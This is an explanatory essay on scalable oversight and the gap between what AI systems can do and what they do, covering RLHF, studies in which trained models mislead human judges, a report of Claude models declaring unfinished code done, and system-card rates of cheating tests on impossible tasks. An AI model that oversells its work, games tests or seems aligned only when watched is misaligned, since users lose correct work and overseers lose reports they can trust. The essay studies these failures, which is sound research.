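# Getting superhuman AI systems to do work that no human can judge: capability, alignment and oversight

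## What does it mean that an AI system can do a task but does not?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task badly, it may lack the ability to do better, or it may have the ability and not use it. Researchers call the first a capability problem and the second an alignment problem. Fixing a capability problem takes more knowledge, more computing power or a better design, whereas fixing an alignment problem takes training that brings out the ability the system already has, and sometimes monitoring.

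The difference between what an AI system can do and what it does causes little trouble in practice until the work is too hard for any person to judge. The trouble then becomes serious, because good and bad answers look alike. The field of scalable oversight developed in response to this problem, and its researchers look for ways to keep supervision reliable when AI systems outperform their supervisors.

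In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, writes that a system needs both capability and alignment to perform well. A system is capable if it "could do the intended task" and aligned if it "does the intended task as well as it could". So any failure at an intended task comes from a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

Leike gives the example of a customer service agent who does not answer a question. The agent may not know the answer, which is a capability problem, or the employer may have told the agent not to give it, which is an alignment problem. The customer hears the same thing either way. Leike adds that it is generally very hard to prove that a system could have done something it did not do.

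Leike gives no formula, but his definitions imply that the shortfall due to alignment is what a model could do minus what it does. Suppose a company wants a model to find all 100 errors in a body of code. The model could find 80 if it used everything it has learned, but it reports 60, and the company sees only those. Of the 40 missing errors, 20 are missing because the model isn't capable of finding them, and the other 20 because of alignment.

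A system can fail to do a task it is able to do without having a will of its own. Leike also gives the example of a computer that restarts without saving a file, although it was able to save it.

A reader commenting under Leike's post objected that the systems in his examples are perfectly well aligned, only with somebody else, because the silent agent does just what the employer wants. That is true, but the definition still holds if one says in advance whose intention counts and what that intention is. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that unless someone fixes it beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" later. Leike separates explicit intentions, such as a request for a summary, from implicit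 ones that users seldom state, such as not making things up. A fluent summary with an invented figure satisfies the explicit request but still fails at the intended task.

### Doing the task and trying to do it

An older and narrower definition comes from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method of training AI on human feedback. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano imagines an assistant who buys apples because he believes the operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, and learning about the oranges would make him more useful but no more aligned. Christiano later called this property intent alignment. In a podcast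 interview with AXRP (2021), he described the stereotypical bad case as a system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Under both definitions, an agent who does not know the answer is aligned, and one who hides it is misaligned from the customer's side. The definitions differ on a third agent, who learned the answer years ago but was trained only to read from a script, and does so. This agent means well and so is aligned under Christiano's definition, but under Leike's there is an alignment problem, because the agent could have answered and did not.

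Christiano prefers the narrow version because a broader one would include many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He concedes that his own version is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what a motive is in a machine, and we cannot simply infer it from the training objective. He notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it.

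Broad definitions of alignment can blur the line between alignment and capability. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a chess program. If alignment means getting a system to do what its maker intends, and the maker intends the program to win, then a program that wins more is both more capable and more aligned. One reply argues that this blur never existed in the original, strict sense of alignment, which covers only methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people and their institutions. The original poster largely accepted this for the danger of human extinction but maintained the objection for everything else, since techniques that bring systems closer to their users' intentions also tend to raise their scores on standard tests.

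The objection succeeds completely against one current usage of "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the meanings of the word into three: reliability at tasks, avoidance of social harm, and avoidance of a takeover by AI. By the paper's definition of the first, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible, so any weakness at chess counts as misalignment.

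Unlike this definition, Leike's includes the words "as well as it could". A chess program moved to a faster computer looks further ahead and wins more because it can do more. It played as well as it could both before and after the move, so its alignment has not changed. If a program has a fault that makes it discard the best move it has found and play the second best, repairing the fault also makes it win more, but this time because it uses an ability it already had. Leike's definition therefore distinguishes gains in capability from gains in alignment, but someone who only counts wins can't tell them apart. Leike admits in a footnote that this is why he used to lump alignment and capabilities together.

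Some measurements suggest that more capable AI systems are not always better aligned in practice. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested AI agents that work at a computer's command line, in settings that contained both useful cues and instructions unrelated to the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a standard test of such work, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70%. On alignment, measured as doing what the task called for and nothing else, GPT-5.5 scored 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%. GPT-5.5 used the cues better than any other model tested, but it often finished the task and carried out the unrelated instructions too. Qwen-3.6-35B, a much weaker model, solved only 31% of the Terminal-Bench tasks but scored 37% on alignment, higher than GPT-5.5.

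It is less certain that this is misalignment in Leike's sense, which depends on whether GPT-5.5 could have told the stray instructions from the real ones. The paper attributes low scores mainly to a limited ability to tell them apart, so part of the difference may be a capability that Terminal-Bench does not measure.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) estimated how much of the variation between models in identifying their intended task is explained by their skill at tasks. Skill accounted for 50% of the variation on Terminal-Bench and 43% on GDPVal, a collection of professional work tasks. On both, a component independent of capability accounted for a further 39%. Capability and alignment therefore overlap considerably, but far from completely. The evidence for the independent component is stronger on Terminal-Bench, where 1.7% of the resampled estimates fell below zero, than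 on GDPVal, where 5.5% did.

Christiano's definition picks out the systems that become more dangerous as they become more skilled, because they work against their operators. Leike's is better suited to asking whether people are getting the work that a system is able to do, and one can apply it without first settling whether the system has motives. It also covers two causes of failure that Leike treats as separate threats on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*: under-elicitation, in which a model performs below its ability because its training never drew that ability out, and scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues an objective of its own. A term that covers both is useful when nobody can judge the work, because an observer may then be unable to tell which of the two is present, or whether either is.

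A drawback of Leike's definition is that ordinary product improvement can count as alignment. *The problem with the word alignment* describes a resulting dispute in which many mainstream AI researchers regard steady gains in reliability as alignment work, while researchers worried about AI catastrophe dismiss them as capabilities research with a safer-sounding name. From here on, "alignment" has Leike's meaning, and "intent alignment" has Christiano's.

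### How a language model gets its abilities and its habits

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to produce text one piece at a time. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. To predict well across textbooks, computer code and court rulings, the model has to learn much of what their writers knew.

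Pretraining does not teach a model the habit of using its knowledge to help the user. The training text contains both correct and faulty proofs, and a model that predicts text well can produce either. The later stages of training, together called post-training, are meant to teach that habit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability have also come increasingly from post-training, though more computing power in pretraining continues to help. Some post-training teaches a model new things and some only draws out what it learned in pretraining, and a higher test score does not by itself show how much of each has happened.

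Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the rewards come from. For some tasks, a program can check the answer automatically, by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, observes that these tasks make good training environments because the checks can be repeated many times with little effort. It adds, on anecdotal evidence, that models seem to do worse on tasks that people have to grade by hand.

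Where no automatic check exists, the reward has to come from somebody's opinion. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces a hand-written reward rule with a model of what people prefer (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), begins with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates examples of requests and good responses until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

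Next comes the reward model. Raters see two answers to the same request, A and B, and pick the better one. From many such choices a second model learns to give every answer a score, r, such that the scores predict the choices. The usual link between them is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half that a rater prefers A. That probability rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

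In the last stage the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is not the score alone but

score − β × (distance from the model before this stage)

where the distance measures how far the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers have moved, and β sets how heavily the movement counts. Developers need this penalty because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer. Far away from those, its scores mean little, and an algorithm in search of high scores will find the places where they are wrong.

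The raters supply preferences, and the reward model learns to predict them. Nobody supplies the correct answer. The procedure rewards good answers if people prefer them to bad ones.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether people prefer the good answers depends on the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

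One of the fuzzy tasks Bowkis and colleagues describe is saying what is in a picture, such as whether it contains a bus. Nobody can write a complete test, in terms of shapes and colours, that would identify a bus in every photograph, yet people can nearly always tell by looking. The example fits the part of the definition about missing criteria better than the part about disagreement, since experts seldom disagree about whether something is a bus. The task is fuzzy but easy to supervise, and human ratings are a good source of reward for it. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class. They think the likelier explanation of why models already write well is that people can recognise good prose when they read it, so training on their feedback works.

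A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically wrong. Deciding what a research paper implies can be such a task. The history of science has many examples, and Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If a model in 1880 had been rewarded according to physicists' ratings of its essays on light, an essay that did without the aether would have scored badly because the raters were wrong.

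Asking more raters and averaging their answers largely cancels random errors, but not systematic ones. The physicists of 1880 erred in the same direction, so a thousand of them would have given much the same verdict as ten, even though there was a right answer. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that the ground truth, meaning the correct answer independent of any judge, is "out there somewhere", but that the people training the system usually do not get it. They have to use substitutes, such as a rater's opinion.

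## Why is work that nobody can judge both a capability problem and an alignment problem?

People can train a model on their own judgments of its work as long as they can tell good work from bad. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike describes the "hard problem of alignment" as how to align systems on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate.

AI models take on harder tasks each year, but the range of tasks that people can evaluate does not grow with them. Training on human feedback rewards what the judges approve of, whether or not it is right. Once tasks are too hard for people to judge, this training neither draws out the model's full ability, which is the capability problem, nor ensures that the model uses that ability for the intended task, which is the alignment problem.

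Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, draws this as a graph with task difficulty on the horizontal axis and AI progress on the vertical axis. As AI progresses, systems can do harder tasks, so their line slopes upwards to the right. The difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not depend on AI progress, so it is a vertical line. Leike expects training on human feedback to start failing at about the point where the two lines meet. His example is a model that writes an entire code base. People already miss many of the bugs in code that other people write, so they would probably approve a large program with subtle faults.

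There is little doubt that AI systems are doing harder tasks, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop at the level of human experts. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give the example of Go, where AI programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

The step about people is less secure. It is true of people working alone, but a company can hire experts, and the experts can use AI to look for errors, which is the idea behind scalable oversight. This help moves the vertical line to the right, and the argument then applies from the new position. The line already matters today. Leike doubts that anybody has a good way to tell which economic policies are good, and governments have been choosing them for a long time. Training a powerful system on millions of such judgements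 would be new. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike said that current training rests on the "fundamental assumption" that people can evaluate what a system is doing, and that this would stop being true.

Some researchers describe the problem of work that nobody can judge as the problem of supervising an agent smarter than oneself. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that the two descriptions are in some sense equivalent, because people want smart agents for hard tasks and hard tasks require smart agents. He finds it clearer to think about the tasks. Focusing on tasks also makes the claim more modest, since a model can do work on one task that people are unable to judge without surpassing them at everything.

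### Three kinds of answer

An example with invented numbers shows how the training goes wrong. A company wants a model to answer hard technical questions correctly. The model can answer in three ways, and human judges decide whether each answer looks right.

| Kind of answer | Is right | Looks right to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 78% |
| Polished | 60% | 90% |
| Brilliant but unfamiliar | 95% | 70% |

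The judges approve about the right number of plain answers. They approve too many polished ones. Of every 100, 90 look right to them but only 60 are, so they approve at least 30 wrong answers. They are too hard on unfamiliar answers, rejecting at least 25 of every 100 even though those 25 are right.

Suppose the model starts by using each kind equally often. At that point, 78% of its answers are right and the judges approve 79%. Training on approval makes the polished kind more and more likely, until the model gives only that kind. The company sees approval rise to 90% but doesn't see the share of right answers fall to 60%.

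The penalty for moving too far from the original model weakens this result but doesn't reverse it. If approval scores 1 and disapproval 0, and the company sets β at 0.1 with the usual measure of distance, training settles on about 70% polished answers, 21% plain and 9% unfamiliar. The judges approve 86% of all the answers in this mixture, and 67% of all the answers are right. A heavier penalty would keep the model closer to its starting point, but the model would then learn little from the judges.

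By Leike's definition, the fully trained model has an alignment problem. It could be right 95% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, because training taught it to answer persuasively when the intended task was to answer correctly. For the company, the same 35-point gap is lost capability, because it paid for a model that can do excellent work and gets the results of a much weaker one.

The loss can also be one of capability in the strict sense, because a model gets better at the kinds of answer that it keeps giving and that earn reward. Suppose instead that the unfamiliar methods were right 50% of the time at first, and that practice with correct rewards would have raised this to 95%. Training on approval would have cut that practice short, so the model would never have acquired the ability and better prompting could not bring it out. Someone who knew only that the finished model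 was right 60% of the time could not tell this case from the first one.

If the company noticed that polished answers mislead its judges and penalised polish, training would favour the plain answers, which are right 80% of the time and earn 78% approval. Nothing would look wrong, because approval would no longer overstate the model's accuracy, but that accuracy would still be 15 percentage points below what the model could achieve. The company therefore needs judges who can recognise the best answers, as well as a way to remove the misleading ones.

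However, training can work even if judges are inaccurate. If their approval rate for every kind of answer were 20 percentage points too low, the rates would be 60%, 40% and 75%, and training would select the unfamiliar answers. General harshness or leniency does no harm as long as judges approve better kinds of answer more often than worse ones. The harm comes from errors that favour one kind over another, and persuasive style is an obvious possible cause. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges make such errors and whether real models learn to exploit them.

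### GPT-3's medicine and AlphaGo Zero's moves

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. The two systems differ in how much their makers needed a judge.

GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies. Cotra thought it had probably learned enough to give better health advice than people get by asking strangers on Reddit or Facebook, and its responses to some prompts suggested that it had. But it was pretrained to continue text as people on the internet would, so its answer to a plain question might be no better than a random user's.

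AlphaGo Zero had no comparable gap. It played better than any human, and Cotra thought even top players probably could not reliably recognise some of its moves as good. This did not harm its training, because the program learned from wins and losses, which are decided by the rules of Go, and nobody had to approve individual moves. She thought that, with enough training, this signal could bring out everything the program was capable of. Leike makes the same point about chess, where people can see who won without understanding the strategy.

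If DeepMind had instead rewarded each move by what professional players thought of it, the training would have discouraged the moves they failed to appreciate. The program would probably have become very good at playing moves that professionals admire, but it might never have learned to play much better than they do, and nobody would have known what was missing.

Health advice has no final score like that of Go, so somebody has to judge which advice is good. A doctor could easily have done that for GPT-3, and one reader of Cotra's proposal worried that the problem would be too easy, because a developer could simply train the model on advice from experts. Ordinary methods did close much of the gap. In 2022 Leike cited OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human examples and ratings, as evidence that developers could make a lot of progress on problems like these. GPT-3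 shows that a model can know more than it uses, but it doesn't show what happens when experts can't judge the work either. Cotra wanted to practise for that later stage by having non-experts supervise a model that knew more than they did, while experts stood by to check the result.

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that alignment would come to limit how useful models like GPT-3 could be. GPT-3 could add numbers, but often only after the user showed it a few worked sums. Wentworth regarded the search for the right prompt as an alignment problem. He classed a failure as one of capability, rather than alignment, if a model that was simply better at predicting text would not have failed. He thought capability was still the main obstacle at the time, but developers knew how to increase it by using bigger models and more data. They had no comparable method for getting models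 to apply that capability to the task at hand.

Wentworth's hardest case was a request for the design of a cheap fusion power generator. GPT-3 continued a text as a human writer would, and human writers who claim to have such a design are mostly cranks. Even a model capable of producing a working design would predict a crank's essay, because that is what usually follows a heading for such a design.

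One commenter asked why a system that imitates people would ever be able to do more than they can. Wentworth replied that it could at least combine what many people know, for example by translating between more languages than any one person speaks. That answer supports only a limited kind of superhuman ability, and the commenter's objection would be strong if systems were still trained only to imitate.

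Reinforcement learning can now reward a result that no human has written, provided that something can recognise it. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, describes models as already leading to breakthroughs in mathematics, where proofs can be checked step by step. Wentworth's difficulty therefore now lies in rewarding the work rather than in imitating it. A fusion generator design can eventually be tested by building it. But training takes thousands of rewards, and nobody is going to build thousands of generators, so the developer would have to base most rewards on simulations or on an opinion about whether the design looks right.

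### Whether very hard work makes bad goals likely

In the example of the three answers, the model has no aims of its own. It gives polished answers because training made them likely, and better judges would fix this. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the abilities a system needs for very hard and novel work make misaligned goals likely, even with good judges.

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, have in mind research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance. One can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The obstacles on the way are too many and too varied for anyone to prepare the system for each of them, so it has to work out new routes as it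 goes. All that the successful routes have in common is that they lead to the outcome. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system able to do such work will be approximately "consequentialist", meaning that it chooses its actions for their results. Their definition amounts to

P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Once we know what state the world ends up in, we learn nothing more about whether the system succeeded from knowing how it brought that state about.

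Such a system also has to learn things that were not in its training. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, for example, invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to do difficult calculations, because the project needed them. A human supervisor could decide what the system learns next, but would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge, and the research would then go little faster than human research. If the supervisor simply approves whatever the system asks to learn, the system is choosing what it learns. Gillen and Barnett therefore expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness on the work people most want help with.

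The last part of their argument concerns training that looks only at behaviour. Suppose a system learning to solve puzzles can cheat by tampering with the program that checks its solutions. The developers watch closely and give low rewards for tampering, and the system stops. It may have acquired something like a scruple, or it may have acquired a false belief, for instance that tampering doesn't work. Its behaviour during training is the same in both cases, so even a judge who catches every instance of cheating cannot tell them apart. In the second case, the system later discovers during its research that the belief was false, and it starts to tamper. Gillen and Barnett describe several other ways in which good behaviour leaves the underlying goal undetermined, and they think any one of them is enough for failure.

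Gillen and Barnett argue that current methods are unlikely to produce a safe system, not that one is impossible, and they expect some sections of their argument to contain mistakes. The least certain part is how much follows from consequentialism. A system that looks for a cancer cure because somebody asked it to, and stays within the limits it was given, is also choosing actions for their results, and they accept that such limits can exist. Hard work therefore seems to require pursuing an outcome, but it does not by itself require pursuing the wrong one. Their conclusion depends on how imprecise behavioural training is, and examples like the one about cheating show that such training can fail, but not how often.

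Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He meant that when a system becomes able to work in areas far from its training, its skills will carry over but its good behaviour will not. Many kinds of training teach a system to think accurately and get things done, because those skills are useful for nearly any purpose. The system's purpose can be almost anything, and nothing comparable pushes it towards what people want. A habit such as allowing operators to shut it down may even interfere with what the system is pursuing, which makes the habit more likely to fail as the system becomes more able.

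Soares's main evidence is human evolution, an example Christiano also used. Even when humans became intelligent enough to understand reproductive fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept the hunger and sexual desire that had served it, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. This is only one case, though, and natural selection has no foresight. Soares grants that human developers can anticipate the problem and change their training accordingly, but he doubts that current proposals are good enough.

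*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reviews three ways in which Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought at the start of 2024 that a model might come to have bad goals. He had put the chance of a catastrophic problem arising from pretraining alone at 5–10%, and he lowered it to 1–5% after seeing no sign of one in much larger models. He had given 20–25% to a danger close to Gillen and Barnett's, in which long training on tasks such as running a business selects for systems that seek resources and power. That was still his greatest concern in late 2025, because developers had done little training of that kind and so had hardly tested whether this happens.

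### Rising scores on work that people can still read

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour. If alignment broke down steadily as models became more capable, such measures should show it by now. Barak does not think alignment is improving fast enough given the higher stakes, and he counts dishonesty and reward hacking among the remaining problems. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions and do not plot data.

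Barak thinks that models have arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep them safe, yet their alignment has kept improving. If so, they passed the crossing point on Leike's graph without the failure that Leike expected. Barak thinks this is because models have shown no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He calls this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, and adds that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

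Others became more hopeful at about the same time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for such optimism is that language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Another is that progress has come in small steps, and developers have been able to correct their mistakes between one model and the next.

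Leike, by then at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since their models weren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger had said much the same a few months earlier. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned", but thought that people could still learn what a model had done by reading the record of its work. Some records were so long that readers needed another model's help, but nothing the model had done was beyond human understanding.

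Barak and Hubinger thus disagree about whether AI work has already outgrown human supervision, though perhaps less than it seems. Nobody can read everything that a large number of AI agents produce, so in that sense it has. But a person with enough time might still be able to judge any single piece of the work. The central argument is about work that people couldn't judge even with enough time, so continued progress when there is simply too much to read is weaker evidence against it than Barak suggests.

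That argument holds even if measured alignment rises steadily, as the company in the example shows. Suppose it tests its trained model on easy questions, which the judges mark correctly. Training has improved both approval and correctness on these questions, and the model might well score 95%. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model is right only 60% of the time on difficult questions. Suppose the company then has the same judges mark the difficult questions. They approve 90% of the answers, up from 79% before training, so the company records another improvement, although the share of right answers has dropped by 18 points. Both tests give encouraging results whether or not training has failed on the difficult questions.

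Alignment is also harder to measure when models can recognise a test. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, the OpenAI researcher expects measures of alignment to "go up like every other benchmark" while models become better at seeming aligned, because they will know when people are watching. Soares predicted in 2022 that such scores would improve and create a false sense of security. He acknowledged that most of the advance evidence he expected had already appeared, so people who doubted him then were likely to keep doubting until it was too late. Good results do little to support or refute a prediction that they will come before the failure.

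Researchers' confidence did not keep rising through 2026. In September, Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him two months later calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". According to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and repairs to reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano's and Barak's views are each one expert's judgement, and they don't show which of them is right about work that people cannot read.

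Measurements on readable work are still useful. A method that fails on readable work is unlikely to succeed on anything harder, and Leike wrote in 2022 that if researchers could not get the models of the day to be very aligned, their methods must be fundamentally flawed. Success on readable work also gives some reason to hope that good behavior will carry over to harder tasks. Testing this requires tasks where the judges make mistakes but the experimenter knows the correct answers, so that the experimenter can measure how often the judges approve answers separately from how often the answers are correct.

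## What do models learn when their human judges miss errors?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set up two tasks of this kind. They trained models on a stand-in for human approval and then asked people to judge the models' answers. The experimenters knew which answers were right, but the judges did not.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

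Having people rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards that resembled human ratings. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, out of 34 on average, because judges in a trial had usually written only two or three simple tests themselves.

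Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judges' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

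In the first case, the judges did worse than random guessing after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless.

The trained reading model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code so tangled that judges had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, and its code was clear, so judges easily found the error.

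Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval concentrates a model's errors among those that judges are least likely to catch. Suppose a model's programs contain 50 crashes, of which judges catch 45, and 50 wrong results on unusual inputs, of which they catch five. Training on the judges' verdicts then removes 40 of the crashes and none of the wrong results. The programs now have 60 errors instead of 100, but judges catch only 14 of them, or 23%, down from half. So judges can miss a larger share of a model's errors even as its work improves. The results of Wen and colleagues are worrying because approval rose and correctness did not.

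### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in this experiment's code while trying to build on it, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to 482 each. The remaining text was usually too short to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It could hardly learn which answers were right, so the way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

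They then repeated the training with the general-preferences reward and a newer model, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This time reward and accuracy rose together. The original team replied that cutting long texts short is common in training, and that a reward model without the story represents real judges, who have no time to check a long source.

The correction does not show exactly what went wrong. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy ended much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had with the old model. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human judging.

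The reading result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A model that cannot find the right answer learns to be convincing when it is trained by a judge that cannot check the answer. The model's inability to find the answer and the presentation it learned both contributed to the result. The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

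When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more correct, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often. This suggests that the reward for approval was at least partly the cause of the misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such a detector had ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a secret cue. On the models trained for approval, the detector did little better than chance. This is only weak evidence against deliberate deceit, because a detector can miss a kind of deceit it was not built to find.

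### Overselling and cheating in 2026

The models in that experiment were small even for 2024. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour in much stronger models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and declared unfinished tasks finished. They did this mainly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

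Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure code so that its operations could run without waiting for one another and could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it had not.

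Lack of ability may explain why the work was incomplete, but it does not explain the misleading report, because the model could evidently detect that something was missing. In another case, a model built a set of multi-step questions but put an intermediate answer in the question, which made the exercise pointless. It presented a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

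Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct lie that was obviously intentional. In the nearest case, a check let a model stop only after it had written that the task was thoroughly complete, and the model sometimes wrote this when it was false. He calls the general habit "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it consists of several tendencies that earned reward in training, rather than a single goal. He guesses that graders of hard-to-check work rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

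These are one heavy user's impressions, and he deliberately pushes models to their limits. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely to persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. He uses the name "Slopolis" for the future he considers most likely when AI takes over AI research, in which very capable systems do poor work that looks good. He leaves open whether that would be mainly a capability problem or an alignment problem.

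Developers measure some of these behaviours themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. It then repeats the tasks with an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the rates for five models.

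| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, only three attempts separate 37.5% from 45%, and the first column shows little real difference between the models. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is much too large to dismiss as chance.

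A model given an impossible task is meant to report that the task is impossible, so failing to complete it is not a capability problem. One sentence of instruction stopped Opus 4.7 from cheating in most of the cases where it otherwise would have, so it was able to avoid cheating. Some of the cheating may come from a misunderstanding, if the model thought its whole task was to pass the tests and the instruction corrected this.

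Such instructions do not always help. The summary *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

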